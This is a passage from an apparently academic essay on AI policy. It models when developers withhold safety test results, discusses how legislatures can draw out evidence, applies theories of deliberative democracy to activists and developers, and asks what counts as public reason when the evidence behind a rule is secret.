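A silent developer may be untested, which has probability q, and its model is then of average safety, 1/2. Or it may have tested and hidden a result below T, which has probability (1 − q)T, and such results average T/2. The average safety of a silent developer's model is therefore

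[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)T × T/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)T]

A developer whose result is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing it and saying nothing, so this average has to equal T. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − q)T² + 2qT − q = 0

and the positive solution is

T = (√q − q) ÷ (1 − q) = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

If a quarter of developers have not tested (q = 0.25), the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. Out of 100 developers, 25 have not tested, and 25 of the 75 that have tested got results in the worst third and hide them. The untested developers' models average 1/2 and the models with hidden results average 1/6, so the average across all 50 silent developers is 1/3. A developer with a result of 0.3 is better off saying nothing, because the legislature will then estimate its model at about 0.33.

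| Chance that a developer hasn't tested, q | Results it hides if it has tested | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – |
| 0.01 | below 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.04 | below 0.17 | 80% |
| 0.25 | below 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.50 | below 0.41 | 29% |

Companies with bad results can therefore stay silent and pass for companies that have no results to report. A legal duty to test prevents this. If everyone knows that every developer has run a given test, q is zero, silence can only mean a bad result, and unravelling starts again. In theory the law doesn't have to require publication, as long as the legislature can confirm that the tests took place.

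The duty has to be strict, because the threshold depends on the square root of q. Even if the chance that a model is untested fell from 25 per cent to 1 per cent, developers would still hide the worst 9 per cent of results, which are the ones a safety rule is meant to address. The law also has to specify which tests count. Otherwise, a developer could test its model thoroughly for rude language without learning what it does with internet access.

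Requiring developers to publish test results without requiring them to test may discourage testing. At q = 0.25, a developer that tests in secret hides its result a third of the time, and the legislature then rates its model at 1/3. The results it publishes average 2/3. Its expected rating is therefore 5/9, against 1/3 if it doesn't test, so testing is worthwhile unless it is too expensive. If the law makes developers publish every result they have, and they all obey, a developer that tests gets an average rating of 1/2. A silent developer also gets 1/2, because the legislature now knows that it hasn't tested. A company that cares only about its rating then has no reason to pay for testing. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) examines whether sellers will test too much or too little when testing and reporting are costly. The answer evidently depends on whether the law lets them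 withhold bad results.

Developers may also break disclosure rules. Dye (2013) assumes that firms with a duty to disclose consider both the penalty for withholding information and the chance that someone eventually finds out. On that view, a duty to test or report achieves little without inspections or some other way to catch offenders. The chance of detection may be close to zero for an internal model that leaves no trace outside the company.

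### Rival informants

Legislatures and courts have long dealt with biased witnesses by hearing the other side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant verifiable information. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker, who knows which facts matter and what each party wants, may not need competition at all, because her suspicion of silence is enough to draw the information out. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can make up for her lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

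Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full revelation is that, whatever the truth is, some informant must want it known. This condition can fail. Suppose the facts justify a rule of 0.40 on the leniency scale, but a naive committee, which believes any evidence it sees and infers nothing from silence, is about to set the rule at 0.48. Developer A has a bias of 0.05, so it would like 0.45. Developer B has a bias of 0.10, so it would like 0.50. Both have records that would bring the rule down to 0.40, but neither produces them because both prefer 0.48.

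Having both developers testify still helps. If only B testified, it would leave a rule uncorrected as long as the rule was no more than 0.20 too lenient. With A there as well, the limit falls to 0.10, twice the smaller bias. Adding more developers would not lower that limit unless one of them had an even smaller bias. A safety group that had the records and wanted a rule 0.05 stricter than the facts justify would correct any rule that was too lenient. If the committee instead proposed 0.32, which is too strict, both developers would quickly produce their records. A developer and a safety group with the same evidence would therefore correct every mistake between them.

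Safety groups seldom have the same evidence as developers. They can question a developer's interpretation of a published test, but they can't present a test that the developer kept to itself. Giving critics access to developers' records may therefore help a committee more than inviting more of them to testify.

Rival developers know a good deal about each other's business, and on some questions their interests are opposed. For example, OpenAI had nothing to gain when Anthropic endorsed quick reporting at the Australian hearing. Rivals may also disagree over a size threshold that covers one company but not another. But they have much more reason to agree on how much inspection the whole industry should accept.

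Competition can help even with unverifiable claims if the informants know the same facts. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which the listener compares two reports and, if they differ, takes an action that both informants dislike. Each then does best to tell the truth if it expects the other to. A committee could question two developers separately about whether real-time monitoring is feasible, and warn that it will impose the strictest option if their answers conflict. But the committee would have to be willing to carry out the threat, and the companies could agree on their answers beforehand. The arrangement also wouldn't work for questions about one company's unreleased models, which the other knows nothing about.

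*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds only one way of consulting informants that withstands collusion, uses no more consultation than necessary, and is efficient, meaning that everyone does as well as if all the facts were known. The decision-maker hears informants with opposed interests one after another, in public. She doesn't need a mediator and doesn't have to commit in advance to how she will respond. A public hearing with a developer followed by a well-informed critic is fairly close to this, unlike a private briefing or a hearing with three developers in a row.

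### Reputation and requests for regulation

The models above describe a single conversation, but developers and legislatures meet repeatedly. If a company misleads a committee this year, nobody may believe it next year, when it has something true and important to say. Smith reports that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain. He suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits if they delay. Either motive could explain OpenAI's late e-mail to Australia.

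Reputation protects a legislature only if lies eventually come out. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected damage to a company's credibility is a tenth of what it would be if discovery were certain. The stakes of each decision also matter. A company could give accurate evidence on minor bills for years, then use the trust it had earned to defeat one that threatened its business. Repeated dealings should therefore make legislators more willing to believe developers on routine matters, where a lie would gain little, than on the rules that matter most.

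Some developers ask for regulation, which is consistent with the cheap-talk model even if they all want leniency. Suppose there are few binding rules, so current law stands at 0.9 on a scale where higher numbers mean more lenient rules. The facts justify 0.4, and the developer has a bias of 0.1. The developer therefore wants 0.5 and will sincerely ask for stricter rules. The committee can believe its claim that current law is too weak, but should still doubt its advice about how much stricter the law should be.

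A large developer may favour expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. It is then biased towards stricter rules, which reverses the conclusions about which claims to trust. With b = −0.05 the cut-offs move to about 0.53 and 0.87, and the vague message is the one that calls for strict rules. Crawford and Sobel assumed that the listener knows the speaker's bias. A legislator often doesn't know even its direction, which may differ from one clause of a bill to the next. The same company could want a costly licensing system for everybody and no inspection of its own internal models. The committee would do better to ask about each clause separately, and to ask for records wherever the company's interest in the answer is unclear.

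## How should people deliberate when the conditions are unfair?

A developer can refuse to answer a committee even when the committee asks precise questions and requests records. Someone who believes in settling disputes through reasoning must then decide how much pressure to use. She can keep arguing with people who aren't listening, or she can fight as hard as they do, but then it is hard to see what difference her belief in deliberation makes. Political theorists have spent about 25 years looking for a defensible position between the two.

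### The activist's challenge

In *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), later translated in a Brazilian journal as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014), the philosopher Iris Marion Young explores this problem through a dialogue between two invented characters, a deliberative democrat and an activist. The democrat thinks good citizens should argue with their opponents and look for terms everyone can accept. The activist thinks powerful people run most real discussions to their own advantage. He prefers pickets, boycotts and sit-ins, though he rejects deliberate violence against people. The democrat finds this unreasonable. The activist replies that he can justify his methods to anyone who asks, and that he uses slogans and mockery because arguments alone seldom attract attention.

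He complains first that elites deliberate all the time, but in meetings closed to the people affected. Young was writing soon after the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, where demonstrators objected to its closed committees. The democrat agrees with this complaint and would join the protest, because a closed meeting is not democratic.

The activist then points out that opening deliberations to everyone does little for people who lack the time, money or knowledge to take part. The WTO held a meeting for non-governmental organisations the day before its main one, but some who went found the agenda fixed and had hardly any time for questions. The democrat accepts this too, but she would still take part and argue for better arrangements.

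The democrat has more difficulty when the activist turns to what people are allowed to discuss. In one of Young's examples, a county welfare department offers an anti-poverty group seats on an advisory council. The council may recommend where to put the welfare offices, but federal and state law has already settled how much money there is and who qualifies for help. The group declines the seats and protests to the state legislature, because it thinks taking part would lend legitimacy to an unjust policy. Young thinks the democrat can answer only by creating other forums, mostly outside official policy-making, where people can question the basic arrangements.

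The activist suspects that even there, people will share assumptions they picked up from an unequal society. Young mentions climate negotiations, in which almost everyone assumed that a high standard of living includes a private car for every family.

A campaign group could face the same choice over AI as the welfare activists. Suppose a government consults on how many days developers should have to report an incident, but not on whether they should run the experiments that cause incidents. On Young's view, a group that objects to the experiments may refuse to take part and demonstrate instead. The drawback is that the developers will then discuss the reporting deadline without the group.

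Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, extend the worry about shared assumptions by arguing that language carries existing inequalities into discussions where everyone formally has the same right to speak. A legislator who calls an intrusion "misalignment", for instance, has adopted a developer's way of describing it. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, report that Alice Siu found that such inequalities distort the outcomes of deliberative polls far less than critics expect. But the organisers of those polls give participants balanced briefing materials and access to competing experts, which is hard to do when one side has most of the facts.

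Young concludes that democracy needs both the deliberative democrat and the activist, though a person usually can't be both at once. Robertson (2001) observes in *Why Can't We Have It All?* that Young is mainly testing deliberative democracy as a guide to what citizens should do. Yet her conclusion doesn't tell them when to argue and when to protest.

### Fung's four principles

In *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, Fung (2005) recommends what he calls deliberative activism, which means persuading people where possible and otherwise using pressure to bring about a fair discussion. He rejects two simpler positions. The first is to use only argument, even when opponents use money and threats. People who do this do not bring a single decision under the rule of reason, and Fung calls them "wishful-thinking political fools". The second is to use every ordinary political tactic until society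 becomes fair. People who do this are more sensible, but their belief in deliberation never affects what they do.

Fung models deliberative activism on civil disobedience. A civil rights protester who breaks the law still wants a society governed by law. She breaks it reluctantly, after trying legal means, and limits the damage. A deliberative activist takes the same approach to the norms of discussion. Fung derives four principles from this comparison.

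Fidelity means that the activist is loyal both to deliberation and to his liberal society, which he regards as flawed but improvable. He therefore puts up with some bad decisions. But if evidence showed that expert administrators ran schools better and more fairly than parents' assemblies did, he should stop campaigning for assemblies to run schools.

Charity means treating opponents as willing to deliberate in good faith until their conduct proves otherwise. Exhaustion means making reasonable efforts to persuade them and to set up a fair discussion before using more forceful methods.

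Under the principle of proportionality, the activist may then apply more pressure the further opponents depart from the norms of deliberation. If poorer residents are missing from a meeting only because they lack time, he may recruit and train them. If a participant claims to be deliberating but refuses to consider certain proposals, he may publish the proceedings of a closed committee or call a demonstration. If officials say that the matter isn't open to discussion, he may turn to social movements and political parties to force a change in the institution. At every stage, his purpose must be to get opponents to reason or to make it harder for them to refuse.

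Fung places these cases on a grid, with equality on one axis and willingness to deliberate on the other. He describes four situations.

| Situation | Equality | Willingness to deliberate | Fung's example | What he permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Roughly equal | Willing | A school run jointly by parents and staff in a wealthy area | Argument only |
| B | Unequal | Willing | Oregon's public meetings on health care | Argument, and help for the weaker side |
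| C | Very unequal | Unwilling, but might change | Harvard University in 2001 | Publicity, political and legal pressure, and civil disobedience if those fail |
| D | Very unequal | Unwilling, with no feasible way to change it | The bodies that set world trade rules | Anything that ordinary political ethics allows |

The remaining corner of the grid covers people who are fairly equal but unwilling to deliberate. Fung calls this egalitarian pluralism, meaning ordinary bargaining among interest groups, and doesn't examine it as a separate case.

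The boundary between C and D matters a lot because Fung's special restraints no longer apply beyond it. Yet deciding which side a case falls on requires predicting whether the opponent could ever change, and an impatient activist could easily decide too soon that the opponent cannot.

### The Harvard sit-in

In spring 2001, students and workers occupied Harvard's administrative offices for 21 days to demand that the university pay all its workers at least $10.25 an hour, which they called a living wage. Harvard's president, Neil Rudenstine, said he had met student campaigners many times and that they had no right to occupy a building to force a different decision. Joseph Nye, dean of the school where Fung taught, wrote that "the ethics of means are as important as the ethics of ends".

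Fung agrees that the sit-in would have been wrong if the university had decided wages by fair deliberation, but he denies that it had. The president and provost set up a committee on the subject in 1999, made up of three administrators and five professors. It heard testimony from students and hourly workers but had none as members. In May 2000 it reported that Harvard's pay was fair and competitive, though it recommended better education and health benefits. According to the campaigners, administrators then treated the matter as closed. The campaigners also said that administrators had met them dozens of times but would not discuss a living wage, and that the Harvard Corporation, the university's governing board, had refused to meet them.

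Fung therefore puts Harvard in situation C. The two sides were very unequal, the administration would not deliberate, and the campaigners had already tried persuasion. The occupation was also limited. It forced some staff to move offices, but it worked mainly by embarrassing the administration, as newspapers covered the story and Senator Edward Kennedy visited the protesters.

The university then set up a second committee of ten professors, four students, three union members and two senior administrators. The committee found that Harvard's pay for its lowest-paid workers fell short of what a good employer should offer. It recommended negotiating a higher minimum with the unions, up to $11.30 an hour, and comparable treatment for contractors' employees.

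This fits Fung's theory well, since pressure produced a more inclusive discussion instead of simply producing a wage. But the campaigners wanted the wage, and Fung concedes that they did not set out to be deliberative activists. Most of his evidence that the administration had stopped listening also comes from them. And we can't tell from Fung's account whether the second committee reached a different conclusion because it heard better arguments, had different members, or nobody wanted another occupation.

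### Who decides that the other side won't listen?

At Harvard, each side said it had tried to reason with the other. This points to a serious weakness in Fung's principles. If people may use pressure once their opponents refuse to deliberate, and each side judges for itself when that has happened, both will soon decide that pressure is allowed. Fung partly admits this. He says that activists weigh the pros and cons internally, in a way that is hard to explain, and he expects sceptical outsiders to call it hypocrisy.

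In *Archon Fung*, a blog post that mostly endorses Fung's argument, Levine warns about activists who are sure they know what a just society would look like. They may conclude that other people are too oppressed to recognise their own interests, and that discussion can wait until after society has changed. Levine finds this arrogant and often self-defeating, because lasting reform usually needs trust and some agreement.

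Robert Talisse defended deliberative democracy against Young in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges* (2005). His *Democracy, Civility, and Semantic Descent* (2023) argues that citizens need shared rules of civility to reassure one another that they are still committed to democracy, but that any such rules are vulnerable to "semantic descent". This happens when people take words meant for judging how they argue, such as "civil", and use them as weapons in the argument. People could easily misuse "unwilling to deliberate" in the same way. A campaigner might say it of a developer that has given her a good answer she dislikes. The developer might say it of a legislator who doesn't accept its technical evidence, and then pay for advertisements against her bill.

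In *Deliberative democracy and the challenge of power*, a master's thesis on Young and Fung, Cooper argues that no one can judge neutrally whether a discussion is fair, because inequalities of power affect every position from which someone could judge it. Cooper thinks deliberative democrats can accept this if they treat their own procedures as fallible.

People can at least make the judgment easier for others to check. A campaign that accuses a developer of refusing to talk could publish what it asked, how long it waited and what reply it got. It could also state in advance what the developer would have to do for the campaign to stop. Activists who can't name any such step are probably more interested in winning than in discussion.

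Some kinds of pressure also have built-in checks. A committee usually has to authorise a subpoena (a legal order to testify or produce documents), and the recipient can often challenge it in court. A publicity campaign needs nobody's approval, so it depends much more on the campaigners' honesty.

### Changing the procedure, and Shapiro's objection

Activists can seldom remove the inequalities behind an unfair discussion, but Fung thinks they can weaken their effects. Trained facilitators can stop confident speakers from dominating, and briefing materials can give everyone some common knowledge. Organisers can also let the weaker side set the agenda or make the first proposal. These measures all depend on the goodwill of the stronger party, which can still use its advantages.

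Fung also recommends changing who has authority. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, reforms gave residents' assemblies power over the city's investment budget. Officials who had been able to dictate projects now had to persuade residents. The officials still knew more about drains and roads, but they had a reason to explain what they knew. A legislature might give AI developers a similar incentive by adopting a strict rule that applies until a developer produces evidence for a looser one.

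Powerful people rarely give up authority voluntarily. In Porto Alegre and in the Indian state of Kerala, left-wing parties had to win elections and impose reforms over the objections of politicians and administrators. Fung accepts this kind of outside pressure if persuasion has failed.

Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, thinks it is a mistake to design political institutions to promote deliberation. Deliberation requires good faith, which no institution can compel. Rules that encourage participants to seek agreement also give power to those who are willing to withhold it. A stubborn juror with time to spare can wear down eleven others who want to go home, and a minority in the United States Senate can use the filibuster to block what most senators want. Shapiro notes that the House of Lords deliberated best after it lost most of its power in 1911, and he suspects the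 two are connected. People have little reason to listen to a deliberative body without power, but once it has power, people with money and strong preferences will bargain there instead of reasoning.

Shapiro's objection applies with some force to AI. A developer can usually keep training models during a consultation, so it loses little by asking for another round of evidence. Fung's principle of exhaustion adds to this problem, because "reasonable efforts" to persuade have no obvious end. A legislature could announce at the start that it will vote on a fixed date whether or not the parties agree. The developer could still use the time to persuade people, but it would gain little by trying to prolong the discussion. Cohen's ideal procedure also ends in a vote when participants cannot agree. Shapiro's objection is therefore stronger against requiring agreement than against exchanging reasons.

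Shapiro would rather have two strong parties campaign on the policies they would enact, with the loser continually challenging the winner in parliament. He distinguishes this kind of argument, in which each side tries to win, from deliberation, in which they look for agreement. An opposition party has a motive to expose a weak AI policy that a government would prefer to leave alone, but it will often have fewer facts to use than the government.

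Companies can also use money to influence party competition. Shapiro, who prefers party competition to deliberation, himself complains that rich interests stifle it by contributing to both American parties. If companies did this over AI, neither party might offer voters a strict rule. Party competition therefore works badly under the same unfair conditions that lead people to look for an alternative to deliberation.

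The two approaches may be more compatible than Shapiro claims. Fishkin and Mansbridge describe Bernard Manin's proposal to organise public deliberation as a confrontation between opposing positions. A committee could hear the best case for and against a licensing rule, let each side question the other, and then try to reach agreement or take a vote.

### When one wrong offsets another

Fung treats pressure as a regrettable means of reaching a better discussion. The philosopher David Estlund suggests that conduct that would spoil an ideal discussion can improve one that is already distorted. In *Deliberation Down and Dirty*, he defends moral standards of civility but argues that they can allow disruptive, embarrassing and even illegal expression. In his view, the more power interferes with reason, the wider the range of conduct that counts as civil. He justifies orderly discussion mainly by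 its ability to help a society discover the truth, so the case for staying orderly weakens when power has already prevented that.

In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, Estlund starts from Habermas's ideal speech situation, in which only the quality of the arguments affects the outcome. He argues that real institutions should not simply copy as many of its features as they can, because the features work together. When one is missing, keeping the others may do more harm than good. Economists call a similar result the theory of the second best.

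Suppose a legislative committee gives every witness 20 minutes. A developer's staff have already spent ten hours briefing committee members in private, while a safety group has had no meetings with them. Equal time at the hearing would preserve the developer's lead. Giving the safety group an hour would break the committee's rule but make members' total exposure to the two sides a little less lopsided.

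The offset has to fit the original distortion. The extra 40 minutes may help if the safety group has good arguments that the members haven't heard, but it would not help much if the problem is that only the developer has the test results. A subpoena for those results would address that directly. An advertising campaign against the developer might balance the developer's own advertising, but it would supply no missing evidence, and if it exaggerated the danger, it would add a second distortion.

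Estlund's view could also cover an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement to publish a safety test her employer has hidden. She violates a rule that normally deserves respect, but she gives others evidence to reason about. She might also give attackers useful details, so it matters what she discloses and to whom. As with Fung's principles, somebody has to estimate how large the first distortion is before deciding how large an offset it justifies, and that person usually favors one side.

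### Self-interest and the wider system

Developers have commercial interests, and early theorists of deliberation tended to think that participants should set such interests aside and argue about the common good. In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (2010), Jane Mansbridge and eight co-authors, including Fung and Estlund, argued instead that people may state their own interests in a deliberation, provided they also respect other people's interests and the demands of fairness. A group can't work out what is good for all its members if some of them hide what they stand to lose. Mansbridge and her co-authors also count some negotiation as deliberative, such as a search for terms that leave both sides better off. They exclude coercive power, meaning the use of threats or force to get one's way.

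On this view, a developer's witness may tell a committee that a reporting deadline would cost her company $10 million a year. If she pretends to care only about small businesses, the committee will find it harder to weigh what she says. But she must not threaten to close a local data centre unless the committee drops the deadline. In practice, "we might have to leave" could be an honest forecast or a threat, and the committee would need the company's figures to know which it was.

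Fung pointed out in 2005 that a deliberative democracy doesn't have to be deliberative in every part. A tax office, for example, may work well as an ordinary bureaucracy. Mansbridge and seven co-authors developed this idea in *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012). They proposed judging parliaments, courts, newspapers, campaign groups and everyday conversation together as a system. The system should produce well-informed decisions, encourage citizens to respect one another, and include everyone affected on equal terms. A one-sided campaign may be poor deliberation in itself but good for the system if it forces a parliament to consider a danger it has ignored.

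The systemic approach can excuse a great deal, because almost anyone can claim that their rudeness helped the system in the long run, and the claim is hard to test. David Owen and Graham Smith objected in 2015 that a system could count as deliberative even if its citizens hardly deliberated with one another.

The approach is still useful for AI policy because it draws attention to faults that examining any single institution would miss. Suppose a committee questions a developer competently, journalists report the hearing accurately, and a campaign group criticises the company in public. Each is doing its job, but if all three rely on the same summary of test results, an error in it will affect them all. Letting an independent tester see the original results would do more to correct the error than adding another committee or newspaper.

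### Frontier developers, issue by issue

A developer may discuss one rule openly and refuse to discuss another, so its place on Fung's grid depends on the issue. At the Australian hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both responded to concerns about late warnings and accepted the case for earlier ones, so incident reporting looks like situation B, in which the parties are willing but unequal. A legislature could ask the affected agencies to propose a reporting deadline before the companies comment, and could pay for technical advisers to help the agencies. It would have no reason yet to pressure the companies into a discussion.

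OpenAI restricted what outside researchers could review after the Hugging Face break-in. In doing so, it acted rather like Fung's participant who agrees to deliberate but keeps some subjects off the agenda. A committee should first ask the company to widen the review, since there may be a good reason for the limits. If the committee gets no adequate answer, it can publish the request and the response, and then use a subpoena.

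Suppose the company that supports incident reporting opposes any requirement to obtain a licence before training a large model. Opposition alone doesn't show that it is unwilling to deliberate. If it explains its reasons, answers objections and says what evidence would change its mind, it stays in situation B, even if the committee dislikes its answer. If it repeats that licensing would destroy innovation and ignores every request for figures, it moves to C. Campaigners might then publicise its failure to provide them, while still co-operating with the company on incident reporting.

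A committee can be charitable to a company and still follow the economists' advice to treat silence as bad news. It can assume the company is willing to exchange reasons while remaining sceptical about facts the company hasn't shown. For example, the committee's chair could tell a developer that she assumes it wants a workable rule, but that the committee will draft the rule as if the test results were poor until it sees them.

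Fung wrote mainly for students, workers and residents, who are weaker than their opponents in almost every way. A legislature knows less than a developer but has far more legal power, so a single scale can't capture the inequality between them. When a committee compels a company to produce records, it uses its legal power to reduce the company's advantage in information. Fung's principles support that use of power much better than forcing the company to stop opposing a bill by threatening it with an unrelated tax.

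A legislature might also deny a seat on an advisory group to a developer that refuses to answer questions. Fung's principles would allow this if the developer had fair warning, lost the seat only on the issue concerned, and could regain it by answering. Estlund would presumably ask whether the exclusion offsets an advantage or only removes a voice. The systemic approach raises a practical worry, since the group could lose the excluded company's knowledge. To prevent this, the legislature could accept the company's evidence in writing and publish it, so that the group would still have the facts and critics could reply.

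## What counts as a public reason when few people can check the evidence?

A legislature can't always publish a developer's evidence, because some test results contain trade secrets and others would help somebody build a weapon. A rule based on such results binds people who may never see them. This creates scarce public reason, a shortage of considerations that everyone bound by the rule can assess and accept. The shortage can also arise when the evidence is public, if people dispute it or can't understand it.

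Suppose a government laboratory gives 60 biology students a planning exercise that stands in for making a dangerous virus. Twelve of the 30 who can use a developer's unreleased model finish it, compared with two of the 30 who have only a search engine. The government proposes letting developers give detailed help with virology only to customers with a permit, which takes six weeks to obtain. The laboratory keeps the exercise secret because it could reveal which steps the model solves. The developer wants the whole result kept secret because rivals could learn about its product. A university virologist who would have to wait six weeks asks the government to explain the reason for the rule.

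### What Rawls allowed

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls divided public reason into political values, such as equal liberty, and guidelines of inquiry, which are the shared rules of evidence and reasoning that people need to apply those values to a particular case. Citizens may rely on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial".

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) argues that people who propose a rule must think it at least reasonable for others to accept it as free and equal citizens. It isn't enough that others understand the reason for it. Rawls remarks that Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. Rawls applied the requirement only to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and only to judges, officials and candidates for office. A virology permit probably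 falls outside those limits, but many later theorists extend the requirement to any law that coerces people.

Rawls held that public reasons can rely on science when it is uncontroversial. But he never explained when science counts as uncontroversial, as Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016) point out in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*. If any disagreement among scientists made a finding controversial, governments would often be unable to act. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists disagreed about masks and school closures, but governments still had to decide what to do. Such a strict standard would also reward anyone who can start a controversy. Tobacco companies paid researchers to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and an AI developer could pay them to cast doubt on a test result.

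Forecasts about advanced AI would not count as public reasons on a strict reading, because they are not settled science. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s, depending on how the question was framed. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gave a median of 2047. People who agree on the date may still disagree about the danger.

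*Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism* (Bellolio, 2019) suggests a looser test that would exclude only claims that reject established scientific facts. Both alarming and reassuring forecasts about AI would probably pass, because there are few established facts about future systems for them to contradict. The test therefore wouldn't help people choose between these forecasts.

In *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, Badano and Bonotti (2020) take a position between these two. They think people must share the standards they use to judge a reason, but needn't all endorse the reason itself. For science they adopt Thomas Kuhn's five standards for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can share these standards and still weigh them differently. A layperson who can't apply them could have learned to if she had spent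 her time differently, so climate science is accessible to her "in principle".

This is a good defence of difficult science, but it doesn't cover secret evidence. Badano and Bonotti accept a limit that the philosopher Kevin Vallier proposed, that nobody can attribute reasons to citizens based on information those citizens can't possibly collect. The virologist could probably judge the students' exercise in an afternoon if she had it, but no amount of study would give her access to the laboratory's files.

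### Evidence, methods and attention

The virologist's first problem is that the laboratory hasn't published all its evidence. Even if it did, she might still disagree with a colleague about what the exercise shows, because they have no shared method for judging the danger from its results. He thinks that someone who can plan the work can probably do it, whereas she knows how often experiments fail even when skilled people run them.

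Doctors have a similar dispute about whether knowledge of how the body works should count as evidence alongside randomised trials. Badano and Bonotti treat it as a disagreement within shared scientific standards. But doctors can often run another trial, which isn't possible for a catastrophe. Kappel (2021), in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, considers citizens who sincerely reject the science behind a law on climate or vaccines. A government can at least refer those citizens to a scientific consensus, which it can't do for forecasts of frontier AI risk.

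People also have limited time to check the evidence. If the full report took a working day to read, a country of 40 million adults would need 40 million working days for everyone to check the grounds for one permit scheme. Almost everyone will rely on someone else's reading, whatever the laboratory publishes. Disclosure makes more evidence available, but it doesn't fix a shortage of shared methods, and it gives busy people more to read.

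### Arguing from the uncertainty itself

The government could leave the test out of its argument and use only premises that both sides accept. Both agree that nobody knows how likely an untrained person is to cause an outbreak with a model's help, that an outbreak would be terrible, and that a six-week wait is a nuisance.

Let p be the chance of such an outbreak in a given year, H the harm it would do, s the share of outbreaks that permits would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the permits. If people are willing to compare expected harm with cost, the scheme is worth having when

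p × s × H > C, or p > C ÷ (s × H)

If permits cost $20 million a year and would prevent half of all outbreaks, and an outbreak would do $10 billion of harm, the permits are worth their cost when the yearly chance of an outbreak is above 0.4 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent can both support the scheme. If the permits cost $2 billion a year, the threshold would be 40 per cent and neither of them would support it. The government can therefore defend a cheap rule while the risk remains uncertain. To defend an expensive one, it would have to raise people's estimates of the risk, but it won't show them the evidence that would do so.

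People can also dispute the other quantities. If a campaigner sets H at the end of humanity, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any rule, and a sceptic may reasonably suspect a trick. Careful wording also has limits. The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can qualify their claims until nobody can reasonably doubt them, but his critics reply that such heavily qualified claims are often useless for policy. For example, it is hard to deny that "models may give some novices some help", but that claim is too weak to justify a six-week wait.

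*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which an American court faced secret evidence of this kind. Judges in Wisconsin were using COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, and the company treated its method as a trade secret. The state's supreme court couldn't verify the method but allowed judges to keep using the program. It required written warnings about the program's limitations and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers did. The court's warnings may have limited the damage, but judges couldn't learn from them how weak the program's predictions were.

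### One rule, different reasons

Rawls wanted citizens to justify fundamental laws by values and standards they share. Convergence theorists, such as the philosopher Gerald Gaus, think people may support the same law for entirely different reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains. A pacifist church, an insurer and a developer could all support AI permits without accepting one another's reasons. The church might oppose anything that helps people make weapons, the insurer might want fewer claims, and the developer might want its rivals to face the same delays.

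Badano and Bonotti object that if everyone else confirms that a reason fits a church's own standards, they have shown only that the reason is private. Kugelberg (2021) takes the middle view that a reason is public if citizens can assess it either by standards they all share or each by their own.

Convergence helps most when people agree on the facts but have different values, and here the facts are missing. The church and the insurer both support permits because they believe the model helps novices. If the students who used the model had better training than the others, both would lose that reason at once. The developer would still have its reason, which never depended on the test, but that would do little to reassure the virologist.

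Gaus's theory also gives objectors a lot of power, because a law isn't justified to someone who, by her own standards, has sufficient reason to prefer having no such law. Christopher Eberle has complained that these objections would defeat most laws. The virologist may well have an objection like this. The government can't reply that she would change her mind if she saw the test, because Vallier, who supports convergence himself, doesn't count information that a person can't collect.

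### Justifying the secrecy

Gutmann and Thompson accept that governments need some secrets, but argue in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that officials must justify the secrecy itself in public. Citizens who can't read a document can still debate whether anyone should be allowed to withhold it, provided they know it exists. Theorists call a secret shallow if people know that something is being kept from them, and deep if they don't. An unreleased model that no outsider has heard of is a deep secret, so the public can't debate whether its developer should be allowed to keep it secret.

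For the virus test, the government would have to announce that the test took place, who ran it, who decided to withhold the details, and why. The danger of misuse is a reason to withhold the exercise and perhaps the students' conversations with the model, but not much of a reason to withhold the scores. From the scores alone, the virologist could calculate that chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 200 such tests. She could also ask how the laboratory assigned students to the two groups.

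Withholding test results to protect trade secrets is harder to justify to a person who bears the cost of the rule, because the secrecy benefits the developer. The government might say that developers would stop volunteering their models for testing if it published the results. She can assess that reason, and she might answer that the legislature should make testing compulsory.

Gutmann and Thompson's test is good at reducing unnecessary secrecy, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. People would have to see the exercise to judge whether it is too dangerous to publish, and a laboratory with a badly designed exercise would have a motive to call it dangerous. Even if the secrecy is fully justified, the virologist knows why she can't see the exercise but still can't tell whether it resembles real laboratory work.

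### Closing the doors

A legislature can ask a few of its members to examine the secret material on everyone's behalf. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), Simone Chambers considers how this affects their discussion. People who must defend their views in public have to work out their reasons and expose them to questions, which Chambers calls the Socratic side of publicity. They also have to appeal to interests that everyone shares, which is the democratic side of publicity.

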